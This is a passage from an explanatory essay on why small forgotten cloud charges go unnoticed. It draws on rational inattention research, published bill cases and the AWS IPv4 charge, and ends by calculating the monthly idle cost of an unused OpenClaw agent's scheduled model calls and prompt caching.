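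Spotify's standard seems stricter than breaking even. The analyst firm RedMonk interviewed the team behind the tool and concluded that months of effort to save the cost of half an engineer is probably not worthwhile. At $200,000 a year per engineer, three months of one engineer's work costs $50,000 and saves $100,000 a year, so it would pay for itself within six months. Spotify may expect its engineers to produce more than their pay on other work. A company can allow for this by using a higher *w*. If an hour of engineering is worth $200 to it, the basic *p\** rises from $33 to $67.

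Incentives can raise the price further. RedMonk found that savings at Spotify go back to the company rather than to the team that made them. If an engineer values a dollar saved for the company at 10 cents, a workload would have to cost $333 a month before two hours on it seemed worthwhile. Money is not the only motive, since Spotify's engineers enjoyed competing to reduce costs and their early savings would have paid for 25 teams. But removing a $29.20 server saves too little to count for much in that competition.

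### Whether people calculate

A busy manager is more likely to read the ten largest lines of a bill and stop than to work out *hw*/(*qT*). The formula could still predict behaviour if people give more attention to larger charges and less to those that are hard to check.

Economists have developed this idea into the theory of rational inattention. As Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, explain, people cannot process all the information available to them, but they can choose what to attend to. In the basic model, a person chooses how much to learn about an unknown situation *x* before taking an action *y*. The person acts as if maximising:

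average value of *U*(*y*, *x*) − *λI*

Here *U* is what an action is worth in a given situation, *I* measures how much uncertainty the person removes, and *λ* is the price of attention. For the test server, the uncertainty is whether anyone needs it, and the actions are keeping or deleting it.

We can compare the model with the formula by choosing *λ* so that answering a 50–50 question with certainty costs $200, the same as the two-hour investigation. We keep *T* at 12 and assume that deleting a server in use would be so costly that the person never risks it. The solution in the review by Maćkowiak and colleagues then implies that the person ignores any server costing less than $16.67 a month. Above that price, the chance that the person deletes an unneeded server is (*a* − 2)/(*a* − 1), where *a* is 2 raised to the power *R*/16.67.

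| Run rate | Chance that the person deletes an unneeded server |
|---|---|
| $16.67 | 0% |
| $20 | 23% |
| $29.20 | 58% |
| $33.33 | 67% |
| $50 | 86% |
| $100 | 98% |

Attention begins at half the break-even price because the person can learn a little with little effort, for example by glancing at the server's label. The formula assumes that the person spends either the full two hours or no time at all. The percentages depend on invented inputs and on one way of assigning a dollar cost to attention, but a gradual rise in attention is more realistic than a sudden change at $33.

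The theory does not require anyone to do this arithmetic. Maćkowiak and colleagues treat habits as shortcuts that may work well in a range of situations, so that people can save closer study for cases that deserve it. Reading only the largest lines of a bill is one such shortcut. It works well on a small account, where the ten largest lines may be the whole bill.

If the tenth-largest line on a large account is $6,000 a month, a manager who reads only the ten largest lines never sees a forgotten workload that costs $1,000 a month, even though a $200 review of it would save $6,000 on average. Because this cut-off depends on the size of the other charges and *p\** doesn't, a workload can cost many times *p\** and still go unread.

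### Evidence that higher stakes bring more attention

Experiments on sales tax support the idea that people notice a charge more when it is larger. In *Attention Variation and Welfare*, Taubinsky and Rees-Jones (2018) had 2,998 people buy household products online at tax rates that varied in size and visibility. They estimate that tripling the tax nearly doubled shoppers' attention to it.

In *Rules of Thumb and Attention Elasticities*, Morrison and Taubinsky (2023) found that some shoppers reacted too little to a hidden tax and others too much, and that higher stakes reduced both errors. They take this as a sign that people use rules of thumb for small sums and make a mental effort for larger ones. This fairly directly answers the objection, since the same people can follow a habit at $29.20 and calculate at $2,920.

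There is some evidence from businesses too. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe a survey of New Zealand firms in which managers had more accurate views of the economy when they expected to change their prices soon or when their profits depended more on getting prices right.

The effect can be weak, however. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed experiments that paid people different amounts for correct answers. In one, participants had to say whether 49 or 51 of 100 balls on a screen were red. Raising the chance of a cash prize from 5 to 95 percent raised the share of correct answers only from 67 to 75 percent. In another, where people judged the size of an angle, there was no strong evidence that higher rewards helped.

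Caplin and colleagues suggest that extra effort does not improve the results of some tasks. Finding out what a server is for can be one of these tasks when the only engineer who knew has left. A larger bill would justify spending more hours on it, but those hours might not produce an answer.

Other findings contradict the theory more directly. *Rational Inattention* itself cites evidence that investors log in to their accounts less often after the market falls. If cloud customers avoid bad news in the same way, they may be least willing to open a bill in the months when it matters most. *Do Consumers Acquire Information Optimally?*, a study of energy costs and household appliances, found little correlation between what people would pay for information and how much it improved their choices. People may therefore investigate charges that are not worth checking and ignore ones that are.

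Together, these studies support the claim that larger charges attract more attention, but they don't show how quickly attention rises with the size of the charge. *p\** is safer for judging whether a review is worth doing than for predicting whether somebody will do it.

### A private cardholder and a large company

The break-even price for the same server is much lower when someone pays for it personally. A private cardholder probably remembers starting it, can delete it without asking permission, and keeps all the money saved. Suppose the review takes half an hour, the cardholder values free time at $20 an hour, and there is an 80 percent chance that they no longer need the server. Over 12 months, *p\** is about $1. If they have forgotten how to use the cloud provider's website and need three hours, *p\** is still only about $6.

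So a private person who sees a $29.20 charge has good reason to look into it, but they may not see it, especially if the provider charges their card automatically. They may also have ignored the service's idle cost when they picked it for its features. Sallee (2014), in *Rational Inattention and Energy Efficiency*, argues that buyers of cars and appliances can sensibly give little attention to energy use, because valuing it takes effort and rarely changes which product they choose. The same may be true of cloud services, but ignoring the idle cost becomes a mistake if the person never comes back to it, because the charge continues long after the choice.

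In a large company, somebody is more likely to see the charge, but tracing and deleting the server takes longer, and nobody involved keeps the $29.20. A mistake may also affect customers. These differences raise *p\** towards $50 or more for a single investigation. But the company, unlike a cardholder with three servers, has enough workloads to make a sweep worthwhile.

A large company also has many people who could check the same charge. *Attention and Social Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants were less attentive when they expected to learn from a peer with a smaller reward for being right. Standard theory predicts the opposite. The procedure may explain part of the difference, because participants paired with high-reward peers had also done their own practice tasks for a higher reward. If the result carries over to offices, a charge too small to interest one employee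 may get even less attention from the others.

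## Testing the thresholds against recorded cases and waste data

If people pay more attention to larger charges, cheap workloads should run longer than expensive ones before anyone finds them. Cloud customers sometimes publish accounts of unexpected bills. Five of these accounts cover what the workload cost, how long it ran and what revealed it, although only some give exact figures.

### Three small bills and two large ones

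*The $30 AWS Bill I Didn’t Expect (And What It Taught Me)* describes how Ijay opened an AWS account in 2023, deployed a small web application and left it alone for months. Ijay returned in 2024 to study cloud computing seriously and found a $30 bill, because the free tier had run out. The post doesn't say how many months the bill covered, so the run rate was $30 a month at most, about the same as the test server's and far above the break-even price of about $1 for a private cardholder. Ijay had good reason to delete the application but hadn't seen the charge.

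Another AWS customer had forgotten some snapshots that added a little to the bill every month. The customer learned of them from an AWS page that lists servers, disks and snapshots in every Region, rather than from the bills. But when a badly written script quadrupled the bill, the customer noticed the jump on AWS's cost chart and traced it to the script.

In *Cleaning Up the Cloud*, Jones, who edits a website for database specialists, describes Azure services that free credits had been paying for. He tries to keep his projects under $150 a month. After Microsoft changed how it managed the credits, they stopped covering his bill, and he found out from a late-payment notice. He writes that if he hadn't recently changed credit cards, he might have paid for a few months before noticing. He then checked the whole account and found many experiments he no longer needed, along with storage and logging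 services that Azure had created automatically. Some had computer-generated names, and he couldn't tell what used them. The failed payment prompted this search, and no single item was expensive enough to have prompted it alone.

Large bills are better documented. In *How I Got Pwned by My Cloud Costs*, Hunt explains that his site Have I Been Pwned, which tells people whether their passwords have leaked, began to cost him about AU$350 a day extra on 20 December 2021. Two publicly downloadable files had grown beyond 15 GB, the largest size his delivery network would store on his plan, so each download came straight from Azure and cost him about AU$2. The invoice arrived on 10 January, but most of his household had COVID and he didn't read it for another 10 days. By then he had spent over AU$11,000 (about US$8,000) more than normal.

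People were using this service and nobody had forgotten it, so it was not an unattended workload, but it shows how long a large charge can go unnoticed. The charge was far above any threshold calculated so far, but Hunt had no cost alert. With its 36-hour delay, Azure's current anomaly alert might have reached him on 22 December, after about AU$875 in charges. Hunt also admits that he had noticed he was paying too much to store logs and had done nothing about it.

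The fifth account, from a consultancy, is Javed's *Why a forgotten RDS replica added $8,600 to one AWS bill*. An engineer created a database replica, a copy that follows every change to the original, for a load test and left the company about a week later. Around the same time, a colleague changed the format in which the original database recorded its changes. The replica could not read the new format and retried every 50 milliseconds, and AWS charged for the data each attempt sent between two of its locations. The bill rose from a steady $3,200 a month to $11,800 in six days, and a finance lead forwarded it to the engineers. The company had a $5,000 budget for the whole account, but spending did not pass it until the fifth day.

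Javed also writes that the retries had been running up the cost for three weeks, which does not quite fit his other dates. The extra $8,600 comes to about $1,430 a day over six days or $410 a day over three weeks. At either rate, the workload would have met both conditions of AWS's default anomaly alert within a day, if the detector had been on and had flagged it. Javed's firm sells such reviews and offers one at the end of the post, so it has an interest in dramatic cases.

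| Workload | Kind of source | Run rate | Time until noticed | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched AWS account (Ijay) | First-hand; the writer makes AWS tutorials | $30 a month at most | Months | Logging in for another reason |
| Forgotten AWS snapshots | First-hand | "Small", no figure | Not given | A list of resources in every Region |
| Azure experiments (Jones) | First-hand | Target of under $150 a month for the whole account | Not given | A late-payment notice, then an audit |
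| Uncached downloads (Hunt) | First-hand | About AU$10,500 a month | 31 days | The monthly invoice |
| Database replica (Javed) | Consultancy | About $12,000 to $43,000 a month | Six days after the bill began to rise | A finance lead reading the bill |

The cases fit the claim loosely. People noticed both of the expensive workloads from the bill, and found the cheap ones through a login, a list and a failed payment. But both large charges were also sudden, so the cases don't show whether people noticed the size of the charge or the increase. The replica had existed for weeks before anyone noticed its cost. None of the five cases shows what happens to a workload that has cost $1,000 a month from the start.

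### A research cloud where users see no bill

If low-cost workloads are easy to ignore, free ones should be even easier to ignore. The Nectar Research Cloud lends computers to Australian researchers and does not charge them directly for nationally funded work. According to Meade and Fluke (2018), in *Evaluating virtual hosted desktops for graphics-intensive astronomy*, its users never see a bill and may not have to account to their departments for what they use. They often claim resources and leave them idle. Meade and Fluke write that on many clouds of this kind, use can be as low as 10 percent even when allocation approaches 100 percent.

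The break-even formula predicts this. Meade and Fluke estimate that Nectar costs AU$200 per processor core per year, or about AU$67 a month for a four-core machine. The institutions that fund Nectar pay for it, so the researcher saves nothing by giving the machine up. Even a one-minute check would not be worth the researcher's time, although a two-hour check might well be worthwhile for the institution.

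The 10 percent figure is weak evidence, however, because it is a passing remark, with no measurements behind it, in a study of whether astronomers could replace their laptops with remote desktops. Low use also doesn't mean people have forgotten a machine. In the same study's "high use" scenario, an astronomer works on a machine for six hours a day, five days a week, 42 weeks a year, which is 1,260 of the year's 8,760 hours, or 14 percent. A cloud running at 10 percent could therefore have a regular user for every machine.

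Meade and Fluke's prices show how the incentive to switch a machine off differs on a commercial cloud. A comparable AWS machine cost AU$0.90 an hour. Over four years, a light user would have paid about AU$690 if they switched it off after every session and about AU$31,400 if they left it on. Meade and Fluke did not observe whether AWS customers switch their machines off, so their study has no comparison group for Nectar users.

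### The charge for IPv4 addresses

A better test would start charging a small price for something free and count how many people gave it up. AWS came close to this on 1 February 2024, when it began charging for a running server's main IPv4 address, the number other computers on the internet use to reach it. The address had been free and now costs half a cent an hour, or $3.65 in an average month. If the test server had a public address, the charge would have raised its monthly run rate from $29.20 to $32.85.

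Addresses that customers had reserved but not attached to anything could serve as a comparison group, because they already cost half a cent an hour (AWS, 2023) and AWS (2024) confirmed that their price would not change. If customers released more of their attached addresses each month after the charge started, but released unattached ones at the same rate as before, that would be good evidence that even $3.65 a month prompts some people to act.

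Two details complicate the design. AWS announced the charge about six months in advance, so some customers may have released addresses before it began. AWS also gives eligible new accounts 750 free hours of address use a month for their first year, enough to keep one address attached all month without charge, so those accounts could serve as another comparison group.

No one seems to have published a count of the addresses that AWS customers held before and after the charge, so nobody outside AWS can tell whether customers released them in large numbers. AWS must have the data, and individual customers could check their own accounts, because AWS's billing export has listed idle and attached addresses separately since July 2023.

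The available figures measure other things. *IP Addresses Through 2025* (Huston, 2026) tracks the addresses that Amazon announces to the rest of the internet as reachable through its network. The total began 2025 at about 155 million, peaked at 168 million in early November, fell by 15.7 million on 5 November and ended the year at about 157 million. The one-day fall shows only that Amazon stopped announcing certain blocks of addresses. It doesn't show that customers gave up addresses, because an announced block can contain any mixture of used and unused ones.

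Amazon also bought fewer IPv4 addresses, about 17 million in 2024 and 10 million in 2025, according to IPXO's *The whales left IPv4. The crowd took over* (2026). Customers returning addresses they didn't need may have contributed to the fall. IPXO, which runs a marketplace for leasing addresses, instead attributes it to growth in AI computing, which needs few public addresses. Huston thinks the large buyers already had the addresses they expected to need.

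Two sources closer to customers' bills don't settle the matter either. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s new AWS charge for using IPv4 is expected to rake in* (2024) reports an estimate by the company Border0 that the charge would earn Amazon up to $1 billion a year. That corresponds to about 23 million addresses in use all year, but Border0 had to assume what share of Amazon's addresses customers were using. Vantage, which sells a tool for tracking cloud costs, sees the bills of tens of thousands of accounts, but neither its *Q1 2024 Cloud Cost Report* (2024) nor its *Q2 2024 Cloud Cost Report* (2024) gives a figure for addresses.

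Some customers did react. The Stack reports that MongoDB, a database company, planned to spend $25 million in one quarter on buying IPv4 addresses to reduce its cloud costs. AWS does not charge for addresses that customers own and bring with them. Huston gives a market price of $26 to $40 per address at the end of 2023, so a purchased address would pay for itself in 7 to 11 months. MongoDB was avoiding the charge rather than releasing addresses it didn't need. Its plan also shows that a charge of $3.65 a month can attract attention when a company pays it on many thousands of addresses.

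Private customers sometimes noticed even smaller charges. Fly.io, a smaller hosting company, had listed a price of about $2 a month for a dedicated IPv4 address but had never collected it. In a forum notice, *We are going to start charging for dedicated IPv4*, it announced that charging would begin on 1 February. One user replied that they had seen the coming charge "by coincidence" when they logged in to check their bill, and had immediately given up the address because they didn't need it. A user named wayne queried a $1.93 charge in *Billed for ipv4 usage below $5.00*, believing that Fly.io did not collect such small sums. In *Having dedicated ip v4 address without opting it for it*, a customer complained about a $6 charge for an address they had never requested.

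These posts are evidence against a fixed price below which nobody notices a charge. They are consistent with the low break-even price for private cardholders, and on an account that normally costs nothing, $2 is the whole bill. They don't show how many customers paid the $2 without noticing. The posts also show why customers who notice a charge may not remove what causes it. One user released the address, which took their service offline, and then could not get a free shared address without entering a credit card.

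### Why waste surveys cannot settle the question

Surveys of wasted spending cover far more customers than a handful of forum posts. Flexera, which sells software for managing technology costs, surveyed more than 750 cloud decision-makers and users. Digital IT News' *Flexera Releases the 2026 State of the Cloud Report* (2026) reports that the survey put wasted cloud spending at 29 percent, the first increase in five years.

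A total like this cannot show whether cheap workloads last longer than expensive ones, because many cheap items can waste as much as a few expensive ones. In the same survey, 76 percent of large enterprises spent more than $5 million a month on cloud services. If one of them wasted 29 percent of $5 million, that $1.45 million could come from 290,000 idle items at $5 a month, 1,450 at $1,000, or anything in between.

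Some of the waste may come from resources that people are using, such as a server twice as large as it needs to be. Javed treats oversized servers and missed discounts as separate kinds of waste, and says forgotten resources are the largest kind among his clients. He gives no figures, and his clients are companies that have asked for help with their bills.

The percentage is also an opinion, because Flexera's *2024 State of the Cloud Report* asked respondents for their "estimated wasted cloud spend". Respondents can count the idle items they know about and perhaps guess at the rest, but they know least about the workloads nobody has noticed.

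Even a perfect list of idle items sorted by price would not be enough. If a company keeps forgetting and removing items at a steady rate, the number running at any time equals the number it forgets each month multiplied by the average number of months each one lasts. Consider two invented companies:

| | New $5 items forgotten each month | Average life | New $1,000 items forgotten each month | Average life | Idle at any time |
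|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 30 | 33 months | 2 | 2.5 months | About 1,000 cheap, 5 expensive |
| Company B | 100 | 10 months | 0.5 | 10 months | 1,000 cheap, 5 expensive |

Both companies waste about $10,000 a month, half of it on cheap items. In Company A, cheap items last 13 times as long as expensive ones, which is consistent with the claim. In Company B, price has no effect on how long items last, and cheap items are common only because people create and forget so many of them. A survey or a single inspection would give the same result for both companies.

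The same reasoning applies to the increase to 29 percent, which Flexera links to the growth of AI workloads. Waste would rise if companies started more workloads and forgot the same share of them, even if they removed the forgotten ones as quickly as before.

### Workloads that leave no story

Published cases have a different gap, because nobody writes about a workload that no one has noticed. This makes cheap workloads look easier to find than they are. Suppose people remove 3 percent of the remaining cheap workloads each month, so that they last about 33 months on average. After a year, about 31 percent are gone. If everyone who removed one wrote about it, the average life in those accounts would be about six months, because they would leave out the 69 percent still running.

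Not everyone who finds a forgotten workload writes about it. Hunt wrote about an AU$11,000 mistake, but someone who deletes a 70-cent backup has little reason to report it unless, like Ijay, they are teaching beginners. The published cases therefore probably include too few small finds, and counting them cannot show how common cheap forgotten workloads are. Remarks from people inside companies cannot fill the gap, because the practitioner whose organisation had dealt with its "big rocks" could describe only savings that somebody had already identified.

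Expensive workloads can also go unrecorded, because nobody can write about a server that nobody has found. The lack of stories about expensive unnoticed servers is therefore only weak evidence that expensive workloads get reviewed.

### Measuring the removal rate from a billing export

An account holder can avoid this selection problem by starting with every idle item, including those nobody has asked about, and following them all forward. The data come from a billing export, a file that lists the account's charges in detail. The calculation has four steps:

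1. Choose a starting month and list everything that was idle. The export gives the price of each item, but the account holder will usually need other records, such as network traffic or logins, to tell whether anyone was using it.
2. Group the items by what they cost in that month, and keep each one in its group even if its price changes later.
3. Count how many items in each group have disappeared from the export a month later.
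4. Divide that number by the number of idle items at the start of the month, and repeat the count for later months.

Old exports are better than new ones for testing the thresholds, because listing idle items today is itself a review, and people who see the list may start deleting things.

An invented example shows what the result might look like for one month:

| Monthly cost | Idle at the start | Removed during the month | Share removed | Average life implied |
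|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10 | 1,000 | 30 | 3% | 33 months |
| $10 to $100 | 200 | 16 | 8% | 12.5 months |
| $100 to $1,000 | 40 | 8 | 20% | 5 months |
| Above $1,000 | 5 | 2 | 40% | 2.5 months |

At 3 percent a month, the cheapest items would last about 33 months on average (1/0.03), and half would still be running after 23 months. Each would lose the company little, though. A $5-a-month item that lasts 33 months costs about $167 in total, compared with $2,500 for a $1,000-a-month item that lasts two and a half months.

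The share removed corresponds to *p* × *s*, the chance that an item is noticed times the chance that it is then removed. The export does not distinguish between them. If the company keeps records of questions and requests to its engineers, it can use them to find when anyone first asked about an item, and so estimate *p* separately.

The result could be misleading if cheap items are mostly backups and expensive ones mostly databases, because people may treat the two differently for reasons other than price. It is safer to compare cheap disks with expensive disks and small servers with large ones. An item that disappears because a program replaced it with an identical one under a new name does not count as a removal. If someone starts using an item again, the account holder should stop counting it from that month. Items whose cost has recently jumped need their own group, since otherwise the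 result would repeat the problem with Hunt's invoice and the database replica.

The average also assumes that people remove the same share every month, but they may quickly remove the items that are easy to identify and leave the obscure ones for years. A company with 12 months of exports can measure the 3 percent, but the 33-month average is a projection well beyond its data.

Small samples also make the rates uncertain, especially for expensive items. If 30 of 1,000 cheap items disappear in a month, the underlying rate is probably between 2 and 4 percent, but if two of five expensive items disappear, it could be anywhere from about 5 to 85 percent. Comparing the top and bottom rows of such a table with any confidence would probably require several years of data from one company or pooled data from several companies.

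With enough data, the pattern could also show why price matters. If people weigh the saving against the effort of a review, the share removed should rise gradually around the break-even price. If alerts prompt most removals, the share should jump near the run rate that triggers them, mainly among items that started recently. In a company where a manager reads only the ten largest lines of the bill, the share might stay low until an item costs nearly as much as the tenth-largest line.

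## Calculating the monthly cost of an agent nobody is using

The forgotten workloads so far have mostly been servers, disks and backups, and anyone with the provider's price list can work out what those cost. A persistent agent is harder to price because most of its bill usually comes from calls to a language model, and the cost of each call depends on how much text the agent sends. An agent's idle cost is what it costs per month when no one gives it work. Two copies of the same program, running on the same schedule, can have idle costs of $20 and $350.

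### How an OpenClaw agent runs

OpenClaw is a free, open-source persistent agent that people instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp. It came out in November 2025 and had more than 370,000 GitHub stars by August 2026, according to *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It runs on the user's own computer or on a rented server.

A host process called the Gateway stays on to receive messages, store conversations and run a scheduler. The language model normally runs elsewhere. When there is something to do, the Gateway sends text to the model, often through a company that charges by the token, a unit of text that is roughly a short word or part of one. According to OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks*, the Gateway saves its schedule to disk, so restarting the computer does not clear it.

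A heartbeat is a scheduled wake-up in which the agent calls its model to check whether there is anything to do. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes a version in which the Gateway prompted the model to read a checklist, follow it, and reply with a fixed phrase if nothing needed attention. OpenClaw discarded that reply, so the user saw nothing.

OpenClaw has since retired heartbeats as a separate feature, but agents still wake up on a schedule. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, setting up a new agent creates an ordinary scheduled job called "Proactive check", which runs every 30 minutes unless the model provider supplies a different interval. Existing heartbeats become scheduled jobs when the user upgrades. The calculations below count both kinds of job as heartbeats.

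One heartbeat every 30 minutes is 48 a day, or 1,440 in a 30-day month. An unused agent will probably run all of them. OpenClaw postpones heartbeats while the agent is busy, so an agent in heavy use may run fewer.

OpenClaw skips the model call if the checklist exists but is empty, but makes the call if there is no checklist. A user who deletes the list instead of clearing it, or who never writes one, may therefore keep paying for 48 calls a day.

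The heartbeat prompt is about 50 tokens long, but the text sent with it can run to 120,000 tokens. Anthropic explains that a model retains nothing between requests, so the program has to resend its instructions, the earlier messages and the results of earlier steps every time. According to OpenClaw's *Token Use and Costs*, the text before the conversation includes descriptions of the agent's tools and skills, several files of instructions and background, and the agent's long-term memory. By default, the heartbeat also runs in the agent's main conversation, so each call includes that history too.

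### The idle-cost formula

The monthly cost is:

idle cost = hosting + heartbeats per month × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Input tokens are the text the agent sends to the model, and output tokens are the text the model writes. Suppose each heartbeat sends 6,000 tokens and gets 200 back, and the model costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The input then costs 1.2 cents and the output 0.2 cents, for a total of 1.4 cents per heartbeat. The model bill for 1,440 heartbeats is $20.16.

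The table gives the model bill for other amounts of input and for a model that costs twice as much. It leaves out hosting and assumes one call per heartbeat.

| Input tokens per heartbeat | Monthly bill at $2/$10 per million | Monthly bill at $4/$20 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $9 | $17 |
| 6,000 | $20 | $40 |
| 30,000 | $89 | $179 |
| 120,000 | $348 | $697 |

Prices differ between models and change often, so an account holder should use the current prices for the agent's model. If both prices rise by the same proportion, so does the bill. At $6 and $30, for example, the 6,000-token agent would cost about $60.

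At 120,000 tokens, the input makes up more than 99 percent of the model bill. Output matters more for a small agent, especially one that reasons at length before answering, because providers generally charge for reasoning as output. If the 6,000-token agent produced 2,000 output tokens instead of 200, it would cost $46 a month rather than $20.

A heartbeat can also take more than one call. If the model opens a file, the Gateway sends the whole context again along with the file's contents. Two calls per heartbeat roughly double the bill, unless the provider discounts the repeated text.

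Most of the input comes from the shared conversation. OpenClaw estimates that running each heartbeat in a fresh session, without the history, cuts the input from about 100,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 5,000. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, that would reduce the monthly bill from $291 to between $9 and $17. However, the user has to choose this setting, which someone who has forgotten about the agent won't do.

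### How old conversations raise the idle cost

An abandoned agent may keep sending the last conversation its owner had with it. OpenClaw used to limit this by starting a new session at 4 a.m. each day by default. According to OpenClaw's *Session management*, the current version keeps the history until somebody resets it and controls its size through compaction, which replaces older messages with a summary.

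The idle cost can therefore depend on what the owner was doing just before they stopped using the agent. Someone who tries it for ten minutes may leave behind a workload that costs $20 a month, while someone who spends a week on a large project with it may leave one that costs $350 a month.

Heartbeats may also add to the history. The earlier version of OpenClaw hid them from the chat window but could still keep them in the stored transcript. Suppose a heartbeat runs every 30 minutes and adds 250 tokens, 50 for the prompt and 200 for the reply, and the Gateway sends all of them back to the model with the next one. An agent that starts by sending 6,000 tokens per heartbeat would be sending 366,000 after 30 days. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, it would cost $1.24 on the first day and almost $35 on the last. The month would cost $538, compared with $20 if the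 history had stayed the same length.

Compaction would probably happen before that. If the model accepts at most 200,000 tokens, this agent would reach the limit after about 16 days, and replacing its history with a summary would lower the cost again. Even so, one day's bill is a poor guide to a new agent's run rate. It is safer to compare the input tokens of a recent heartbeat with those of one from a week earlier.

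### When a caching discount raises the bill

Many model providers offer prompt caching, which means they charge less for text they have processed recently because they can store the result and reuse it. This should work well for an unused agent, because nearly everything it sends is the same as last time.

According to Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions*, reading text from the cache costs a tenth of the normal input price. Writing text to the cache costs more than normal input, up to twice as much, so caching saves money only if a later request reads the text before the cache expires.

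With OpenClaw's default settings, an idle agent may never reuse its cached text. OpenClaw's *Anthropic (Claude)* lists "short" caching, which lasts five minutes, as the default for customers who pay by the token, and "long" caching, which lasts an hour, as an option. Heartbeats come every 30 minutes, so a five-minute cache expires about 25 minutes before the next one, and the customer pays to write the same text to the cache again.

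The next table uses the $2 and $10 prices and assumes a 25 percent surcharge for writing to the short cache. The last row assumes the agent has already filled a one-hour cache and ignores the small cost of adding each new heartbeat to it.

| Caching | 6,000 input tokens | 120,000 input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20 | $348 |
| Expires before the next heartbeat | $24 | $435 |
| Still available at the next heartbeat | $5 | $37 |

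One setting makes the larger agent nearly 12 times as expensive. If writing to the cache cost twice the normal price, that agent's cost in the middle row would rise to $694. The setting would make less difference to the cost of a heartbeat that needs several calls, since the later calls could read what the first one wrote to the cache.

OpenClaw suggests using heartbeats to keep a cache from expiring, for example every 55 minutes. This makes sense if the owner will be back soon. Suppose the context is 120,000 tokens and writing it to an hour-long cache costs twice the input price, or 48 cents. Each heartbeat costs 2.6 cents. After about 16 hours, the heartbeats have cost more than letting the cache expire and writing it again. If the owner never returns, they cost about $20 a month to preserve a saving of less than 50 cents.

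*Saving 52% on Claude API Costs with Cache Optimization* describes a related problem. The owner of an OpenClaw agent analyzed 30 days of conversation, with more than 3,400 messages, and found that the agent's heartbeats had been keeping the wrong cache available. The 52 percent saving is the owner's own figure for an agent in regular use, so the saving for an idle agent could be higher or lower.

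### Adding the cost of the machine

When the Gateway runs on a rented server, the hosting cost is the server's rent. On a machine like the $29.20 test server, the 6,000-token agent costs about $49 a month in total, and the 120,000-token agent about $378. The Gateway does little work between heartbeats, so it may be able to run on a cheaper server. If that server cost $5 a month, for example, the 6,000-token agent would cost about $25 a month in total.

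The model provider often bills separately from the server host, so an account holder has to add the two charges to get the idle cost. Deleting the server stops both charges, because the scheduler that calls the model runs on it, but cancelling the model account leaves the server running.

On a home computer, only the extra electricity counts as hosting. A small computer that draws 10 watts uses 7.3 kilowatt-hours in an average month, which costs $1.46 at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. A desktop drawing 60 watts would cost $8.76. If the computer would be on anyway, the extra cost is close to zero. The model bill stays the same unless the computer sleeps or someone switches it off. If it were off for eight hours each night, the heartbeats would resume each morning, but they would fall to 960 a month and the small agent's model bill would fall to about $13.

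Some people connect an agent to a model through a subscription with a fixed monthly fee, where the provider allows it. An extra heartbeat uses part of the allowance without adding to the bill. If the owner took out a $40 subscription only for the agent, its idle cost is $40 plus hosting. If they would pay for the subscription anyway, the agent adds only the cost of hosting, though it may leave them with less of the allowance for other work.

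A subscription's fixed fee can cover a lot of idle use. For customers who logged in to Anthropic with a subscription, OpenClaw's earlier default was one heartbeat an hour, rather than two. At 120,000 tokens each, 720 heartbeats a month send 86.4 million tokens. These would cost about $174 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, but the subscriber isn't charged for them separately.

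Someone who rents a GPU, a processor suited to running language models, can avoid paying by the token by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The rental company charges for every hour, so the number and length of the heartbeats don't affect the bill. The GPU costs $365 in an average month at 50 cents an hour, or $1,460 at $2 an hour.

An idle agent uses little of the GPU time its owner pays for. If each heartbeat keeps the GPU busy for 30 seconds, 48 heartbeats a day take 24 minutes, less than 2 percent of that time. Counting only model charges, buying the same heartbeats from a provider at $2 and $10 would be cheaper than a 50-cent GPU until each one carried about 126,000 tokens.

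Shutting down the GPU may not stop all the spending. According to *Automation payloads*, OpenClaw checks whether a local model server is available before it runs a job that uses a fresh session. If the server isn't available, OpenClaw tries the fallback models the user has listed, and skips the job only when it can reach none of them. A paid provider on that list could start charging for jobs that used to run on the GPU.

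| Arrangement | What the owner pays for | Idle cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Rented server, 6,000 tokens per heartbeat | Server and tokens | $49 |
| Rented server, 120,000 tokens per heartbeat | Server and tokens | $378 |
| Small home computer, 6,000 tokens | Electricity and tokens | $22 |
| Small home computer, subscription bought for the agent | Electricity and a $40 fee | $41 |
| Small home computer, subscription needed anyway | Electricity | About $1.50 |
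| Rented GPU at 50 cents an hour | Machine time | $365 |
| Rented GPU at $2 an hour | Machine time | $1,460 |

The token prices in this table are again $2 and $10, without caching, and the GPU also runs the Gateway.

### A night of heartbeats for $18.75

One reported bill was well above these estimates. Notebookcheck's *Free to use AI tool can burn through hundreds of Dollars* describes an OpenClaw user whose agent sent about 120,000 tokens to an expensive Claude Opus model with each heartbeat, at roughly 75 cents a time. About 25 heartbeats overnight, mostly to check whether it was daytime, cost $18.75. Benjamin De Kraker, apparently the same user, estimated that ordinary use could add $20 a day, according to Notebookcheck.

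The figures are consistent with each other. At one every 30 minutes, 25 heartbeats take 12.5 hours, about the length of a long night. Heartbeats running around the clock would cost $36 a day, $252 a week and $1,080 in a 30-day month. Notebookcheck gives about $250 for the week.

The formula gives only 24 cents for a heartbeat of this length at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and 48 cents at $4 and $20. A single call would reach 75 cents if input cost about $6.25 per million tokens, which is a $5 list price plus a 25 percent surcharge for writing to the cache. The agent may therefore have been refilling an expired cache all night. Notebookcheck does not break the price down, and a higher list price or a second call per heartbeat would also explain the 75 cents.

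The case supports two of the formula's inputs, the half-hourly schedule and the possibility of a 120,000-token context. It can't be used to check the multiplication, because the $6.25 comes from the bill itself. It also covers only one night, and the owner was using the agent during the day. Whether a context that large would last through a month without use depends on the version of OpenClaw and its reset settings.

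An unattended agent may still be working on a standing task, which can cost far more than its heartbeats. Notebookcheck also cites Reddit users who reported paying $8 every half hour for an agent to process new posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. At that rate, a 30-day month would cost $11,520.

### A bill that slower heartbeats barely reduced

Another OpenClaw user made the heartbeats less frequent and expected the bill to fall in proportion, but found weeks later that it had hardly changed. They then added up the tokens from all the model calls in each conversation.

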